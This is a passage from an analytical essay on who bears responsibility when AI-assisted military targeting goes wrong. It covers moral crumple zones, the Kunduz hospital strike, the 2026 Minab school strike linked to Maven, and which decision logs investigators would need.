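Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, worries about the opposite of a responsibility gap, where the operator takes too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at an altitude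 where they had little practice doing so. Many accounts blamed the crash on pilot error.

The second Patriot shooting in 2003 looks similar, since an Army board faulted an officer who may never have known his crew had shot at an aircraft. Requiring human approval can put more people in this position because it ensures that every attack has a named approver, whether or not that person could have prevented it.

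Filler worries about more senior people. He calls military AI a potential "moral car wash" because commanders could come to see violence as technically authorised by the system and not as their own choice. A 94% confidence score and a completed checklist may make an attack feel like a result instead of a decision. *Controlling Command* (Giordano and Annett, 2026) likewise warns that AI's apparent precision and neutrality can hide moral disengagement.

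Filler offers no experiment that measures this effect. Officials used paperwork the same way long before computers, as Filler acknowledges by citing Hannah Arendt on bureaucracies. The effect is plausible, but nobody cited here has shown how strong it is or whether software makes it worse than a long staff report would.

The two worries are compatible, because after a bad strike a general may say that he relied on a tested system while a captain loses her job for pressing the button. Lavender could be an example if the officers' accounts are accurate, since senior commanders allowed them to adopt its lists, yet the officers gave each approval themselves. An inquiry can guard against this by asking what each person it blames could have done differently, and what they would have had to give up to do it.

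Filler also sees a danger in avoiding AI altogether. If a well-tested program would kill fewer civilians than a slower human process, a commander who chooses the human process to keep a clear conscience accepts deaths he could have avoided.

### Four engagements

Suppose a database lists a launcher site that the enemy left years ago, the software proposes a strike there, and the commander approves it. If she honestly believed that the site was military, she has probably not committed a crime. Blame depends on whether a feasible check would have revealed the mistake. If a recent photograph was easily available, she and her staff share the blame. If the software showed an old photograph and hid its date, much of the blame shifts to whoever designed or accepted that display. Whoever was responsible for keeping the database up to date may also share the blame.

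**A machine errs within its limits.** A commander lets drones attack launchers in a valley for two hours, and one attacks a crane lorry there. The drone stayed within the order's limits, so the commander answers for the order. She may deserve no blame if the drones had done well in realistic tests and she had done what she could to keep civilians out of the area. She deserves a good deal of blame if she knew that the drones often confused lorries with launchers. In either case, her state may owe the driver's family something.

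**A machine exceeds its limits.** This time the drone attacks 200 metres outside the area, and investigators need to know why. The enemy may have jammed its navigation, the supplier may have known about a fault and not disclosed it, or the commander may have ordered the drones to act without further orders if the radio failed. In the last case the commander can hardly claim that the drone disobeyed. A first breach may surprise everybody, but a commander who hears about it and releases the same drones the next day cannot claim to be surprised by a second.

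**A commander overrules a correct proposal.** Suppose software recommends firing at an approaching aircraft, but the commander refuses because he thinks it may be friendly. It is an enemy drone, and it kills six of his soldiers. His refusal broke no law protecting civilians, so he would answer mainly to his own service and to the soldiers' families.

An officer who refuses a proposal to fire and then loses soldiers to the target should not be judged by that outcome alone. Suppose he refuses every proposal that depends on a single sensor. Over a year there are 100 of them, and 60 would have hit friendly or civilian aircraft. His rule prevents those 60 wrong attacks but lets 40 real threats through. An inquiry into the one that killed his soldiers will find from the log that he refused a correct proposal. If services punish such refusals but excuse officers who approve wrong proposals from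 tested software, officers will learn to approve everything.

A real case with no reported AI involvement offers a parallel. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. A wounded officer, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, alleges that commanders had dismissed repeated warnings about drones, and officers told the Associated Press that two generals went ahead with the site knowing that it lacked drone defences. The Army concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, and the readable parts of its report recommend no discipline, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The lack of recommended discipline doesn't clear anyone, since an official said that the inquiry looked for facts and that finding misconduct would have required a different type of inquiry, according to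 IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*.

### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked the wrong building in Kunduz, Afghanistan. It fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières and killed 42 people.

The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing. A communications failure kept them from receiving data that included the no-strike list, which the hospital was on. They were looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized, but their equipment directed them to an empty field. They then searched for a building that matched the description and settled on the hospital. Shortly before firing, they sent its coordinates to headquarters, where nobody noticed that they were on the no-strike list.

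In April 2016 the Pentagon announced that it had disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties ranged from counselling and reprimands to removal from command. Investigators found that some of the 16 had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, said the strike was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Médecins Sans Frontières thought the penalties far too light and wanted an independent inquiry. The US military made condolence payments of $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person wounded.

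The service held people to account, including some well above the crew, and the state made some payment. No court examined whether the errors were serious enough to be criminal.

### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have (Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*).

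CENTCOM ordered the military's investigation, and a general from outside the command led it. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) stated in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but the article was relaying a New York Times account of a preliminary internal finding. As of September, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

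The underlying mistake is fairly well established. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and it kept its military classification after it was separated from the base. Commercial satellite images show the separating walls and entrances by about 2017, and painted walls and play markings in 2018. An American analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

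Claims about the part AI played are less certain. The Pentagon has said on the record that its forces used Maven throughout the campaign. Everything more specific about Minab comes from unnamed officials, including some who worked on the unreleased inquiry. They told reporters that:

- Staff fed the site into Maven with its old classification, and it came out among the recommended first-day targets.
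- Maven helped to condense hours of work on target lists into minutes.
- Some CENTCOM staff relied on the software too much and expected it to flag stale intelligence.

Several outlets have repeated these points, but their accounts all draw on one Bloomberg investigation, so they do not independently confirm each other. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. None of these accounts claims that Maven misidentified children as soldiers in an image, or that it launched an attack without human approval. They also do not report what the approving officer saw, or for how long.

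The strike may well have happened without Maven. An old database entry can mislead a human staff too, and the attack on the Kunduz hospital shows that people can miss a protected building on their own. But Maven may have removed some chances to notice the error. The clearest failure was that nobody seems to have been assigned to check for stale data. Some staff thought the software did it, while people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and one person familiar with it said it had already found anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had promised one.

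Staff cuts removed another check. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and CENTCOM's team fell from ten people to one. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had left it out of the planning. Spending 15 minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken ten people about 25 hours each, or one person more than six working weeks. The officials were unsure whether a review would have caught the mistake, but the school was visible in commercial images, so this would have been one of the easier errors to find.

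In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

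The mission's view is that something short of intent may be enough for a war crime, which conflicts with Votel's reasoning about Kunduz. The law on this is unsettled. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in cases about attacks on civilians, while the Rome Statute normally requires intent or knowledge. A planner who knew that many of the target files were old and went ahead anyway would be easier to call reckless than an officer who trusted a file that looked current.

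The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for several months, but officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but this may have little effect while the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way.

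Congress can also hold the department's political leaders to account. On 10 November, the House voted 211 to 204 to send a resolution to impeach Hegseth to a committee, which effectively killed it (CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*). The resolution accused him of dismantling safeguards for civilians and mentioned Minab, but most of it concerned other matters, so the vote is little guide to who was responsible for what happened at the school.

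### What an investigator would need

Most of the open questions about Minab are about what particular people saw and did. Software could record much of this automatically.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The screen as the officer saw it, with the date of every source | Whether anyone could have noticed that the intelligence was old |
| Time spent on the target, and which files the officer opened | Whether anyone checked the original evidence |
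| Alternatives offered and rejected, including waiting or looking again | Whether a less harmful choice was available |
| The software version, its thresholds and who set them | Whether the mistake began before the officer was involved |
| Objections, refusals and orders about pace | Whether the officer could realistically have refused |

The *Vincennes* inquiry could check the crew's memories against the ship's data tapes. Without the tapes, it would have had to rely on what frightened people remembered. Filler therefore thinks that AI could make it easier to hold commanders to account, if nobody can tamper with the logs. But he distinguishes tracing a decision from making somebody answer for it.

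The time an officer spent on a file is not a reliable measure of how carefully they reviewed it. An officer who kept a file open for ten minutes may have been on the telephone, and one who spent 20 seconds on it may have studied the same site the day before. If the log recorded only the final click, responsibility would always fall on the operator who made it. The log also needs to record who chose the threshold, cut the number of reviewers and set the number of targets.

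Someone outside the chain of command also has to be able to read the records. The Army's report on Port Shuaiba is nearly 400 pages long, and more than 50 pages are fully blacked out. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could learn from a targeting log how to fool the software, but a cleared inspector or a congressional committee could examine the full version without publishing it. The force would have to save these records for every approval, because nobody knows in advance which ones an investigator will need.
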